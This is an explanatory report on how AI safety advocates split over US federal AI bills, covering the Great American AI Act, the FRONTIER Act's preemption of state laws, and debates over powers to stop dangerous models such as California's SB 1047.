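# When Safety Advocates Oppose Safety Legislation Over How It Is Designed

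## What it means for safety advocates to oppose a safety bill

Safety advocates are people and groups whose declared purpose is to reduce a harm, such as the dangers of artificial intelligence or social media. They sometimes oppose a law aimed at that harm because they object to how it would work. In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require the largest AI companies to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and accept outside checks on those plans, but it would also override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Brendan Steinhauser heads the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws. He praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control over AI but opposed it because of the override, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan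 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Two weeks later his group was among more than 130 signatories of Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), which credited the draft with "some worthwhile provisions" but asked Congress to reject it.

Others with the same worry supported the draft. In a Washington Examiner article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University, urged Washington to take it up. Her main reason was that it would require independent checks on the most powerful models. A split occurs when safety advocates who share a goal take opposite public positions on the same bill, as Steinhauser and Hadfield did.

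### How American laws come about

In the United States, Congress makes law for the whole country, and each state can pass its own laws that bind companies doing business there. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted safety laws for advanced AI. A federal law can override state laws on the same matter, which is called preemption. States may pass stricter rules if the federal rule is a floor, but not if it is a ceiling.

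Opposing a discussion draft is partly an attempt to change its text. Legislators publish discussion drafts to collect comments before they formally introduce a bill, and the text may change many times before it becomes law. Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act in this form. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), Obernolte said he wanted to hear from "stakeholders, experts, and the public" in order to strengthen the draft.

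Congress often leaves the details of a law to a government agency, which issues regulations that bind companies much as a statute does. This process is called rulemaking. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, gives an example of why it can matter. Illinois's AI law requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but gives no agency explicit power to define those standards. Under the federal draft, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would write rules on who may audit, what an audit must cover and how auditors avoid conflicts of interest. But an agency whose leaders do not care about the subject may write poor rules, and Bullock doubts that the current commerce secretary would make this a priority.

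The federal attorney general, who heads the Justice Department, and state attorneys general, who are usually elected, can sue companies on the public's behalf. Under the draft, they would share much of the enforcement, and state attorneys general could choose to receive the companies' non-public safety reports, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Finally, a sunset clause ends a provision on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The draft's override of state laws would lapse after three years, which Trahan's office described as a way to force Congress to stay engaged. The federal center's powers would also end after three years, Roll Call noted, so the clause would remove part of the new protection along with the limit on the states.

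In AI bills, a frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Statutes define the category by computing power and revenue, and the heaviest duties in the Obernolte–Trahan draft begin at $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. An independent evaluator is an outside body that checks a developer's safety work. Some bills use the term "auditor," and the Obernolte–Trahan draft uses "independent verification organization."

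### Positions between yes and no

Advocacy groups can do more than simply support or oppose a bill. The California State PTA, the state's parent-teacher association, publishes the positions it can take. "Support" commits it to work for a bill's passage. "Support if amended" means that it wants part of the bill changed and will work for passage once that happens. "Oppose unless amended" means that its lobbyist works with the bill's author on a provision that conflicts with the association's policies, and the association changes its position if the provision is removed. "Oppose" commits it to seek the bill's defeat. A group may also stay neutral for reasons other than indifference. On ballot measures, for example, the association may do so because its existing policies conflict with one another.

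Not all groups use these labels the same way. ACSA (2010), an association of school administrators, defined "oppose unless amended" as seeking a bill's defeat until the bill's author addresses the association's concerns, which is much more combative than the parents' version.

A group can also withdraw support after a bill is amended. In September 2025 the campaign group Tech Oversight sent a letter headed "Removing SUPPORT" to the California state senator behind SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots. In the letter, *SB 243* (2025), the group objected to four late amendments, which it argued weakened the bill's protections and could limit people's ability to seek redress. Common Sense Media, a children's media group, also withdrew its support, and both groups backed a rival bill (CalMatters, 2025).

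The official record can omit positions between support and opposition. The California Senate Human Services Committee notes only letters that clearly say "Support" or "Oppose" to the current version of a bill, and excludes conditional ones. The California Senate's *Policy on Support and Opposition Letters* sets the same rule for another committee. A group that would accept a bill after one change must therefore register as a supporter or an opponent or go unlisted, so a reader who counts names in a committee's analysis will probably see a sharper split than there was.

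Labels for positions on bills are looser in Congress, so a group's position has to be inferred from what it asks for. Bullock effectively took an "oppose unless amended" position on the Great American AI Act. He wrote that it should not pass as drafted, but that a similar bill with a narrower override of state laws and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. He also predicted that most of the AI safety community would move to support or neutrality if the override clearly applied only to state laws that the new federal rules replaced. In September 2026 a coalition that included the Alliance for Secure AI and Common Sense Media sent senators a letter, published by the AI policy nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), with its minimum conditions for any federal framework: binding standards set by government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal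 floor that leaves states free to add rules.

The Consumer Federation of America (2026) was less interested in bargaining. "Rather than support or amend this bill", it urged Congress to work on privacy, scams, chatbot liability and other matters. The Demand Progress letter falls between these positions. Its signatories told Congress to reject the draft but called several of its proposals legitimate and invited Congress to pass them separately. By August, the policy manager of one signatory, Caleb Knapp of the Alliance for Secure AI, was worried about where the fight might lead. In *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), Knapp still defended the states' record but warned lawmakers not to let the dispute over state laws derail legislation that the country needed.

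### Four different objections

Advocates may oppose the same bill for different reasons, so an amendment that satisfies one may leave another's objection unaddressed or make it stronger.

**The bill is too weak.** Advocates who make this objection are comparing the bill with a better one. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said the draft's duties were "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). The Demand Progress signatories complained that the draft would not require companies to make their products safe or keep dangerous ones off the market. They thought it lacked enforcement before harm, the power to penalize or stop a company before any damage has occurred. Advocates disagreed about whether that power was missing. Hadfield read the draft as letting an attorney general ask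 a court to block a model that a verifier had found too dangerous, while Bullock thought it unclear what would follow if a verifier judged a company's precautions inadequate.

Weakness alone is a poor reason to oppose a bill, since a modest law usually protects people better than none. Americans for Responsible Innovation stated in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) that it would never oppose a thoughtful federal framework merely for falling short of what it preferred. The group acted consistently with this when Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu proposed the American Leadership in AI Act, a milder bill about research resources and infrastructure. In a statement from the group, its president, Brad Carson, called the bill thoughtful but insisted that it did not justify overriding state laws.

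Safety advocates may oppose a weak bill because of lock-in, the tendency of an enacted law to block or delay a stronger one. Bullock fears that the draft could keep a framework adequate for 2026 in place indefinitely while the technology advances. But he also thinks that even a badly run federal regime could give a later, more willing government legal powers to use. People who agree about the danger can disagree about which outcome is more likely, because that is a guess about politics.

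**It takes away protection people already have.** This objection compares the bill with current law, and a bill can fail that comparison even if its own safety rules are good. Carson objected to the Great American AI Act on these grounds, saying it would turn a floor into a ceiling. Stronger federal duties might reduce the loss, but the direct remedy is to leave the state laws alone. Bullock also counts future laws. He thinks the greater loss would be the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as the risks become harder to deny. His objection therefore also depends on a forecast, and someone who expects little from state legislatures will think the loss is smaller.

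Some advocates oppose a safety bill because they think its method would harm the people it is meant to protect. A duty of care, for example, legally requires a company to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm but doesn't list the exact steps. A social media company that owes this duty to children may find that the cheapest way to avoid penalties is to remove frank discussion of suicide or sexuality, which would cut off teenagers who went there for help. An age limit may require both children and adults to give identity documents to companies that the same advocates distrust. Heavier fines won't win over these critics, because heavier fines give companies more reason to overreact. Whether the critics are right depends on how companies respond to the law, which nobody knows when the bill is up for a vote.

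Tech Oversight's letter on the chatbot bill combines two of these complaints. The group thought the amended text was too weak and said it could give parents "a false sense of protection". A parent who believes the law has made a chatbot safe may watch a child's use of it less closely, so a weak law could be worse than no law.

**The bill shields the company.** Some bills impose duties on a company while reducing its legal liability. They usually do this through a safe harbor, which protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. A bill may also omit or remove the private right of action, which lets injured people, and not only the government, sue under a statute. An article reproduced on the California Senate's *In The News* page quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thought AI companies could most easily rally behind a federal standard that would shield them from most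 legal liability as part of a trade.

Opponents often accuse a bill of shielding companies from liability when their complaint is about something else. Two union presidents called the Great American AI Act "a giveaway to the AI industry", but the harm they described was the blocking of state laws. According to Trahan's office, the draft would preserve product liability claims. Its immunity would protect independent evaluators from lawsuits over losses from models they had audited. The two complaints overlap, because a company that no longer has to obey a state law also escapes the penalties for breaking it, but they call for different amendments.

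### Opponents with other goals, and companies that want rules

Someone who thinks catastrophic AI accidents are too remote to legislate about may oppose the same draft, but that isn't a split among safety advocates, because that person disputes the goal itself. The quickest way to distinguish the two kinds of opposition is to ask what change would end them. Bullock wants the draft to have stronger safety provisions and a narrower override. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, backed the effort in general but wanted changes to what it called an "aggressive auditing regime", the part that Steinhauser and Hadfield liked.

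Safety language is a bad guide to who is a safety advocate, because trade bodies seldom speak against safety. TechNet, which represents technology executives, welcomed the draft as a step towards rules that would promote "safe and secure AI innovation" and avoid a patchwork of state laws. The Computer and Communications Industry Association first opposed California's chatbot bill, then supported it after the amendments, saying that it would "provide a safer environment for children", CalMatters reported. The same amendments led Tech Oversight to withdraw its support. Both organisations claimed to speak for children's safety, but they disagreed about whether the company should have more duties or fewer. An industry objection may still be right. NetChoice may have a point that audits could expose trade secrets, and the argument deserves an answer whoever makes it.

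AI developers that campaign for safety rules are harder to classify. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "far too blunt an instrument". The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes him alongside Public Citizen. Khan (2026) recounts in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework two days before the Obernolte–Trahan draft appeared. Anthropic later drafted its own bill. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as converging on outside verification.

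These companies may be sincere, but they are not safety advocates as this report uses the term, which excludes any company the bill would regulate. A developer's disagreement with a campaign group therefore does not count as a split among safety advocates. Regulated companies are excluded because they have other interests in the outcome. A developer would have to follow any rule it proposes, and so would its competitors, and one national rule may cost it less than several state ones. An outsider cannot tell how much of the developer's position comes from fear of the technology and how much from these interests, and the company probably cannot always tell either.

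Advocates have a different sort of interest. Hadfield developed the idea of licensed private verifiers, which the draft would write into federal law, with colleagues at Fathom, a nonprofit. Neither she nor Fathom would face the duties the draft places on developers, so both count as safety advocates, but a reader weighing her support for the bill should know that part of its design is hers.

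## Preemption: whether federal law should override state safety laws

The Great American AI Act included an override of state laws in exchange for Republican support for new federal safety rules. Obernolte had long wanted Congress to override state AI laws, and Bullock recounts that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would sign on to a bill that did so. Trahan agreed, and wrote that she was moved to support the bill by Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The terms of the deal changed twice between June and November, so the same groups had to judge three versions.

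### The trade in the June draft

The June draft would have required large developers to publish and follow plans for preventing catastrophes, report serious safety incidents within 15 days and imminent dangers within 24 hours, and hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day, Roll Call reported. According to Trahan's office, the center would have received $100 million a year, compared with its current appropriation of $15 million, and could have paid technical experts more than the usual federal pay scale allows.

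Many of these duties already existed in state law. Bullock noted that the drafters had taken some transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. He still thought the federal version was much more valuable because a federal agency could write detailed rules. California can make a company publish a safety plan but can do little if the plan lacks substance. xAI, for example, meets the California requirement with a plan that Bullock called "barebones". Under the draft, the Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for such plans. New York's law gives its Department of Financial Services some power to write rules, but Bullock doubted that the department could supervise California software companies as rigorously.

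Bullock also had a longer-term reason for wanting a federal system. AI may become a serious national security problem within ten years, possibly within two. The federal government would then have to do most of the regulating, because no state has the staff or constitutional standing for it. An agency can't acquire the necessary expertise in a few months, so he wanted Congress to start paying for it now.

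In return, states would have lost the power to enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, meaning that federal rules would replace them and state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules instead. It said the draft would "preempt" two other California laws. Roll Call pointed out that the bill did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The Washington Examiner reported that the draft would not override state safety laws such as Illinois's, although Trahan's office had said the draft would federalize that law.

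California would have given up the two other laws without getting equivalent federal rules in return. AB 2013 makes developers of any size publish summaries of their training data, while the draft's transparency rules would have applied only to frontier companies. SB 942 makes AI companies with more than a million monthly users watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate, and the draft would have replaced this requirement with voluntary federal standards. Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The draft arguably met this test on catastrophic risk, but it failed on watermarks.

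### The argument over one clause

Bullock concluded that the draft contained the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good. He reached this conclusion because he feared the preemption clause would override far more than the three frontier safety laws that federal rules would replace.

Bullock's argument begins with the phrase "specifically regulating", which no existing federal preemption law uses, so judges would have no direct precedent to follow. The phrase is narrower than "relating to", which would cover any state law with a connection to AI. It is broader than "expressly regulates", the wording of the federal junk email law, which overrides only state laws that explicitly name the forbidden subject. He inferred that judges would probably look past a state law's wording to its effect.

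Courts have treated comparable clauses that way. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court considered a federal law that bars states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned the sale of meat from certain pigs, which on its face regulated sales, not slaughter. The Court struck the ban down because it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". The justices reasoned that otherwise any state could regulate slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in ways it disliked.

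Bullock noted that the draft's definition of development covers choosing what a model learns to do, fine-tuning it (training it further, usually on a narrower set of examples) and deciding before release whether it is safe enough. Under that definition, if judges look at a law's effects, the clause would override any state law that a company can realistically obey only by changing how it trains its models, even one written as a rule about products. Bullock thought several existing laws would almost certainly be overridden, including parts of a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, and Colorado's law on automated decisions. He thought the chatbot laws many states have passed to protect children might be overridden too.

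*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply on the blog Out of Control, agrees that judges would not let states use clever wording to get around the clause, but argues that Bullock misdescribed what it covers. Bullock repeatedly wrote "AI development" where the draft has "AI model development", and the draft defines AI models and AI systems separately. A model is the set of numerical values that results from training. An AI system is a product or service, which may contain a model along with much other software. Only a few companies train frontier models, whereas companies and hobbyists build hundreds of thousands of AI systems every year, and probably millions.

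Under the draft, a developer deploys a model by making it available for others to use, copy or combine with other software. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's released model is therefore working after deployment, and the draft expressly preserves state laws on products that incorporate a model. State legislatures often call the company that builds the hiring tool a "developer", so a state law about developers can be mistaken for a law about model development.

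Most of Bullock's examples look much weaker on this reading. The majority of companies that Colorado's law covers do not train models, so the clause would exempt at most the few that do. Texas's law bars its attorney general from seeking civil penalties over a system that has not been deployed. The blogger conceded that the clause would catch the frontier safety laws, California's law on training data and part of its privacy regulations. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also read the override as limited to laws that target model development.

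The blogger is probably right about most existing laws. The line between model and system is less clear when a company fine-tunes a released model into a companion chatbot and offers it to the public. Fine-tuning before release counts as development under the draft, but customers see only a product. A judge would have to decide whether the chatbot counts as a model or a system, and many businesses may be in this position.

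### Testing both readings on Idaho's chatbot law

Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act is a useful test because Bullock listed it only among the laws that the clause might override. It applies to operators, meaning anyone who makes a conversational AI service available to the public. They must disclose certain information, have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, take measures to protect minors, and offer account and privacy tools.

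The blogger argued that an operator could do all of this without changing the model, by editing the chatbot's standing instructions, filtering its output, adding parental controls or passing some conversations to a human reviewer. Many operators rent their model from another company and could not retrain it. Idaho's act also exempts a model's developer from liability when a third-party operator violates it, which makes it hard to argue that the act regulates model development.

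On Bullock's reading, the question is whether an operator could realistically comply without changing the model. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) gave the least optimistic answer in its analysis of the draft, writing that "all core safety work" happens during development and that companies that deploy a model can't make the changes that meaningful compliance requires. It claimed that the only way to comply with state laws on chatbots and self-harm was to train the model differently. ARI meant this as a reason to reject the override. But if a judge accepted it, an AI company would have a very strong argument that Idaho's act works as a command to model developers, just as California's sales ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses.

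ARI's claim seems too strong for this law. Retraining may well be the better way to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, but a company can use ordinary software to disclose that its chatbot is a machine or to send a suicidal user to a crisis line. Idaho's act would probably have survived under either reading of the June clause, even for a company that trains its own model and runs the chatbot, because offering a chatbot to the public happens after deployment.

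A stricter law would have been more vulnerable to the override. Idaho might have found, for example, that filters were not working and required companies to test how a model responds to suicidal teenagers before releasing it. The override would have blocked Idaho from enforcing that law for three years, however judges read the word "model", because the draft's definition of development includes "evaluating and deciding, prior to deployment," whether a model meets safety thresholds. The blogger's argument therefore works much better for the laws states have now than for those they might want next, and Bullock had always been more worried about future laws.

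### Whether the trade was worth making

Safety advocates could agree on what the clause meant and still disagree about whether to accept it. Before the draft existed, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, made the best-developed case for a deal in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*. He thinks that people worried about catastrophic risk from AI have less political influence than they suppose, and will have even less as the public pays more attention to AI. Voters care about jobs and children. Groups that represent those concerns joined safety advocates to defeat a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, because it threatened laws that each of them valued. Leicht expected these groups to have little reason to fight for rules about frontier models, and expected negotiators to drop those rules if they had to cut something from a large AI bill to win a vote.

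Political spending would make this worse. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm a16z and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started with $100 million. Leicht predicted that the fund could not stop popular child safety laws but could frighten members of Congress away from a safety clause few voters had heard of. He thought safety advocates could never spend enough to protect every lawmaker the fund might threaten.

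He therefore wanted a bargain before the November 2026 midterm elections, with Congress passing strong rules on frontier AI and overriding state laws on frontier safety and some other subjects. His essay otherwise urges compromise, but he set a fairly demanding condition for the override. Copying California's law into federal law would not be enough; Leicht suggested at least light testing before release, or some regulation of the companies themselves.

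Bullock also argued that doing nothing has drawbacks. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its model Fable 5, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. Whether or not that was wise, officials had to improvise with legal powers meant for other things. Bullock expected that without a statute, the government would keep handling dangerous models case by case, with little process or accountability. The states can't fix this, because they have no say over how federal agencies use their powers.

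In June, more than 130 groups, including the service workers' union SEIU, Public Citizen and Common Cause, urged Congress to reject the bill. They described the states as the only enforcers protecting people from AI, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). They also denied that companies faced a confusing patchwork of state rules, writing that states had passed very few regulatory laws on AI and had deliberately harmonized those. In their view, the bill would halt such lawmaking until the override lapsed, to prevent a problem that "has not materialized".

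Industry groups count state AI laws differently. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported the Computer and Communications Industry Association's finding that states had introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. The association's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, and because it covers state AI laws in general, it is poor evidence for an override limited to model development. The signatories' position is well supported on frontier safety, since Bullock describes the transparency provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws as substantially identical.

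The signatories were less careful about what the draft would do. Demand Progress called it a federal ban preventing states from regulating AI, and its adviser Colin McGlynn said states would no longer be able to address harms such as pornographic deepfakes and chatbots that flirt with children. Those harms come largely from products in use, which the draft left to the states. The groups might agree with ARI that states can't regulate products effectively if they can't also regulate the model inside. That argument depends on the technical claim that looked too strong in Idaho's case. The claim is more plausible for algorithmic discrimination, where the evidence is often in records that only the model's developer holds.

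Both Democrats and Republicans opposed the override. On June 16, more than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove it, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*. Common Cause Massachusetts, the Disability Law Center and local chapters of the progressive network Indivisible also asked Trahan to reconsider, and Roll Call noted that ARI had launched advertisements in her home state before the draft came out.

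### July: a narrower override with no end date

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which kept the parts of the draft on frontier models and rewrote the override. The bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas where it sets federal rules: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Trahan's office wrote in its summary that the bill would preserve generally applicable laws, laws protecting minors, rules on how people use and deploy AI, and states' rules for their own purchases. Under these terms, Idaho's chatbot act would remain in force. The stricter version that required testing would also be preserved, to the extent that a court saw it as a law protecting minors.

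The word "new" in the summary is puzzling. Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, but a ban on new obligations might seem to leave existing laws alone.

The new override was close to the one-for-one exchange that Bullock had asked for, and he changed his mind. "This is by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction," he said in *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Leicht called it "a good bill" and "actually worth going for". Knapp, whose colleague Steinhauser had opposed the June draft, described the new bill as imperfect but the strongest federal bill on frontier AI so far. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought it was meaningfully better than the draft but still had important issues. Trahan's staff chose these quotations, so they don't measure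 opinion among safety advocates as a whole, but they show that several critics of the earlier text were willing to praise this one in public.

Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, changed its position the most. It opposed the June draft but offered to work with the sponsors. It thought the override reached too far and would keep states from passing even light rules on transparency and evaluation. After the July rewrite, its senior policy counsel, Nicholas Garcia, called the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)" for binding rules on frontier models. Congresswoman Lori Trahan credited the group's criticism for much of the improvement, according to her office's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*. As a sponsor, Trahan has an interest in this account, but the order of events supports it. Within seven weeks, the sponsors had removed most of what the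 group objected to, and the group then changed its position.

ARI kept its position after the revisions. Its president, Brad Carson, welcomed some of them in a statement, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, and objected to the timing of the override. It would displace state laws immediately, but the market of licensed evaluators that is supposed to oversee companies in their place "will take years to set up".

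The bill's deadlines resolve only part of this problem. According to Trahan's office, the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing evaluators. But that post does not exist yet, and evaluators would still have to apply, qualify and hire staff once the rules were out. Companies can publish safety plans and report incidents without an evaluator, so the gap would mainly affect independent checks. Illinois would lose the most of any state because its law requires audits. Those audits had not begun when Bullock wrote in July, so for a time the bill would replace planned state audits with a federal system that was also not yet running.

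A small amendment could fix much of the problem by keeping state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which praised the bill, asked Congress to do this in its statement in the collection from Trahan's office. The sponsors would give up little by agreeing if they expect the federal system to start on time.

Carson's other complaint is harder to fix by changing a date. Between June and July, the sponsors replaced a broad override that would have expired after three years with a narrow, permanent one. This helped advocates who mainly feared for child safety or consumer laws, because the bill no longer affected those laws. The result was mixed for those who feared lock-in. Under the June draft, a state that wanted to demand more from frontier developers could have tried again in 2029, but under the July bill it would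 have to persuade Congress first.

The agency could adjust the bill's thresholds, but perhaps only upward. The bill covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and its heavier duties begin at $1 billion in AI-related development spending over three years. Trahan's office described a power to raise these thresholds by regulation but mentioned none to lower them. If dangerous models could be trained with less computing, Congress might have to amend the law before federal rules could reach them. Whether states could step in would depend on whether judges regarded a law about such models as a law about "frontier AI". Carson also worried that loose drafting could extend the override to state laws on AI that harms patients and consumers. Bullock and the blogger had a broader version of this argument over the June draft.

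### The 2016 chemicals law

Environmental groups faced a similar trade when Congress rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. The old law was so weak that in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of an asbestos ban issued by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Several states had meanwhile written their own restrictions. The 2016 law, known as the Lautenberg Act, ordered the EPA to review chemicals already on the market by fixed deadlines and to judge their risks without weighing costs. In exchange, states lost some of their power over the chemicals that the EPA took up. The Environmental Defense Fund supported the bill as a great improvement on a law that barely worked. The Environmental Working Group opposed it, in part because of the limits on states.

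The override applied to one chemical at a time. Once the EPA had defined the scope of a review, states could not add new restrictions on that chemical until the review ended or its deadline passed, which could take about three years. A final federal decision then overrode state restrictions on the uses the EPA had reviewed. Restrictions states had adopted before April 22, 2016 stayed in force.

Both groups could later point to evidence for their view. The EPA missed many of its deadlines, and it did not ban chrysotile asbestos, the last kind still in use in the United States, until March 2024. The Environmental Defense Fund, which had supported the law, sued over how the agency was carrying it out. But the old law had produced no such ban in its last 25 years. The EPA's slowness also did less damage to state powers than it might have, because states remained free to act on any chemical the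 agency had not taken up. Maine in 2021 and Minnesota in 2023 could therefore pass broad restrictions on products containing PFAS, a family of very long-lasting chemicals.

The FRONTIER Act had no such link between federal work and the loss of state power. It would have restricted states just as much if the Commerce Department worked slowly, so the request to delay the override is more important than it may look.

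### November: from ceiling to floor

On November 19, Trahan published a new summary of the bill, in which "floor preemption" replaces the July clause. Broadband Breakfast reported that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, although Trahan had not yet released the full text. If the text matches the summary, it will address ARI's original complaint that the bill turned a floor into a ceiling. It would also make the timing problem and the missing sunset much less serious, since states would never have to give up stronger laws.

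A floor is hard to apply when a state law is stricter in some ways and looser in others. California could clearly keep a rule that required faster incident reports. But if New York required a different kind of audit, stricter about cybersecurity and looser about biological weapons, someone would have to decide whether that law was "more protective", and companies would probably ask a judge.

Criticism from safety advocates may have produced this change. In September a separate coalition, including the Alliance for Secure AI and Common Sense Media, had told senators that any federal framework should leave states free to add rules. Another possible explanation is the midterm elections, in which Democrats won a House majority about two weeks before Trahan published the summary. In June, House Democrats had been divided between compromise and sweeping regulation, according to Roll Call's *Rush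 to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026), and their own AI commission had said that the June draft did not meet "the enormity of the moment". Axios had predicted that if Democrats retook the House, their own framework would probably displace Trahan's bipartisan one. After the election, Trahan needed her own party's votes more than before and had less reason to make concessions for Republican ones. The July revision is better evidence that criticism can change a bill, because the sponsors narrowed the override while Republicans still controlled the House.

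The election results also bear on Leicht's forecast that safety advocates would have less bargaining power after November. So far, waiting seems to have brought them a better offer, but he wrote before Mythos changed how Washington regarded frontier AI. He also warned that a partisan bill would be unlikely to get through the Senate. That warning still holds, and a better offer in a summary would do little for advocates if the bill can't pass.

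It is unclear whether Obernolte will accept a floor. Trahan's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, referred to "her updated" act. In July his office promoted the bill as "a uniform national standard" that would prevent a patchwork of state regulations, which a floor would allow to continue. In June he and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it. The White House wants a "minimally burdensome national standard", and to enact a law, a Democratic House would need either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

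Industry has even less reason to agree. Broadband Breakfast noted that the Computer and Communications Industry Association was not among the organizations Trahan's office quoted praising even the July version. Companies might accept audits in return for a single set of rules, but a federal floor would subject them to audits while leaving state laws in place. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the midterms may bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

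If Congress passes nothing, California, New York and Illinois will keep their laws, but those laws may be challenged in court. A December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws, which it can do without a new statute.

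## The power to stop a dangerous AI model

California's frontier AI law makes companies disclose how they manage catastrophic risk but gives no official the power to keep a dangerous model off the market. An earlier California bill would have granted that power. Since 2024, safety advocates have argued with AI companies, and sometimes with one another, about how strong that power should be and who should hold it.

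### Acting before the damage

A disclosure duty makes a company publish its safety plans, report test results or tell officials about accidents. The state can fine a company for hiding a bad result, but the duty doesn't stop the company from releasing the model once it has published the result. Liability lets victims or the state sue after the damage, and the prospect of paying is supposed to make companies careful. It works less well against catastrophes, because the damage may exceed everything the company owns and it may be impossible to show which model helped the attacker. Enforcement before harm may mean fining a company for poor precautions or ordering it to delay, withdraw or shut down a model.

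Either an agency or a court can order a dangerous AI model off the market. An agency can act within hours and can hire people who understand the tests. A judge usually takes longer and knows less about AI, but is harder for a president to pressure. Many proposals involve both. If the agency can block the model first, the model stays off the market while the company challenges the order in court, but if the agency has to persuade a judge first, the company can keep selling the model in the meantime.

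The law must also settle how much risk justifies an order. Bills often set a threshold in deaths or financial damage, and some also require the danger to be imminent. This condition can matter more than the threshold. A model that gives useful help with building biological weapons might lead to thousands of deaths, but the danger might not count as imminent because nobody knows who will misuse the model or when.

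The burden of proof is easy to overlook in a law for stopping dangerous AI models. An aircraft maker has to show the Federal Aviation Administration that a design is safe before airlines can fly it. Makers of most other products may sell them until somebody proves they are dangerous. Tests of AI models often give ambiguous results, and in those cases the side with the burden of proof loses.

### SB 1047

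California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and later versions also required a training cost above $100 million. Developers would have had to guard against "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. They would have needed the ability to shut a model down completely. Each year they would have had to certify their compliance, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. The attorney general could have sued a company for inadequate precautions before any harm occurred, and a court could have fined it a share of the cost of training the model or ordered a shutdown.

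Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Project Action and Encode, which was then called Encode Justice. Anthropic responded in July 2024 with a "support if amended" letter. The company asked Wiener to drop the new office and to allow enforcement before harm only when a company failed to write or follow a safety plan, when it lied about the plan, or when there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Each company would decide what went into its own plan. If a catastrophe happened, a court could consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the company had been careful enough. Anthropic thought this would make companies work hard on their plans, and that a new state office would not know enough to write good rules for them.

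In August, Wiener accepted much of this. He removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause, and let the attorney general seek fines only after harm or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. But he kept the attorney general's power to ask for an injunction, a court order to stop an activity, and the bill still forbade companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. So a judge could probably have kept such a model off the market before the danger became imminent.

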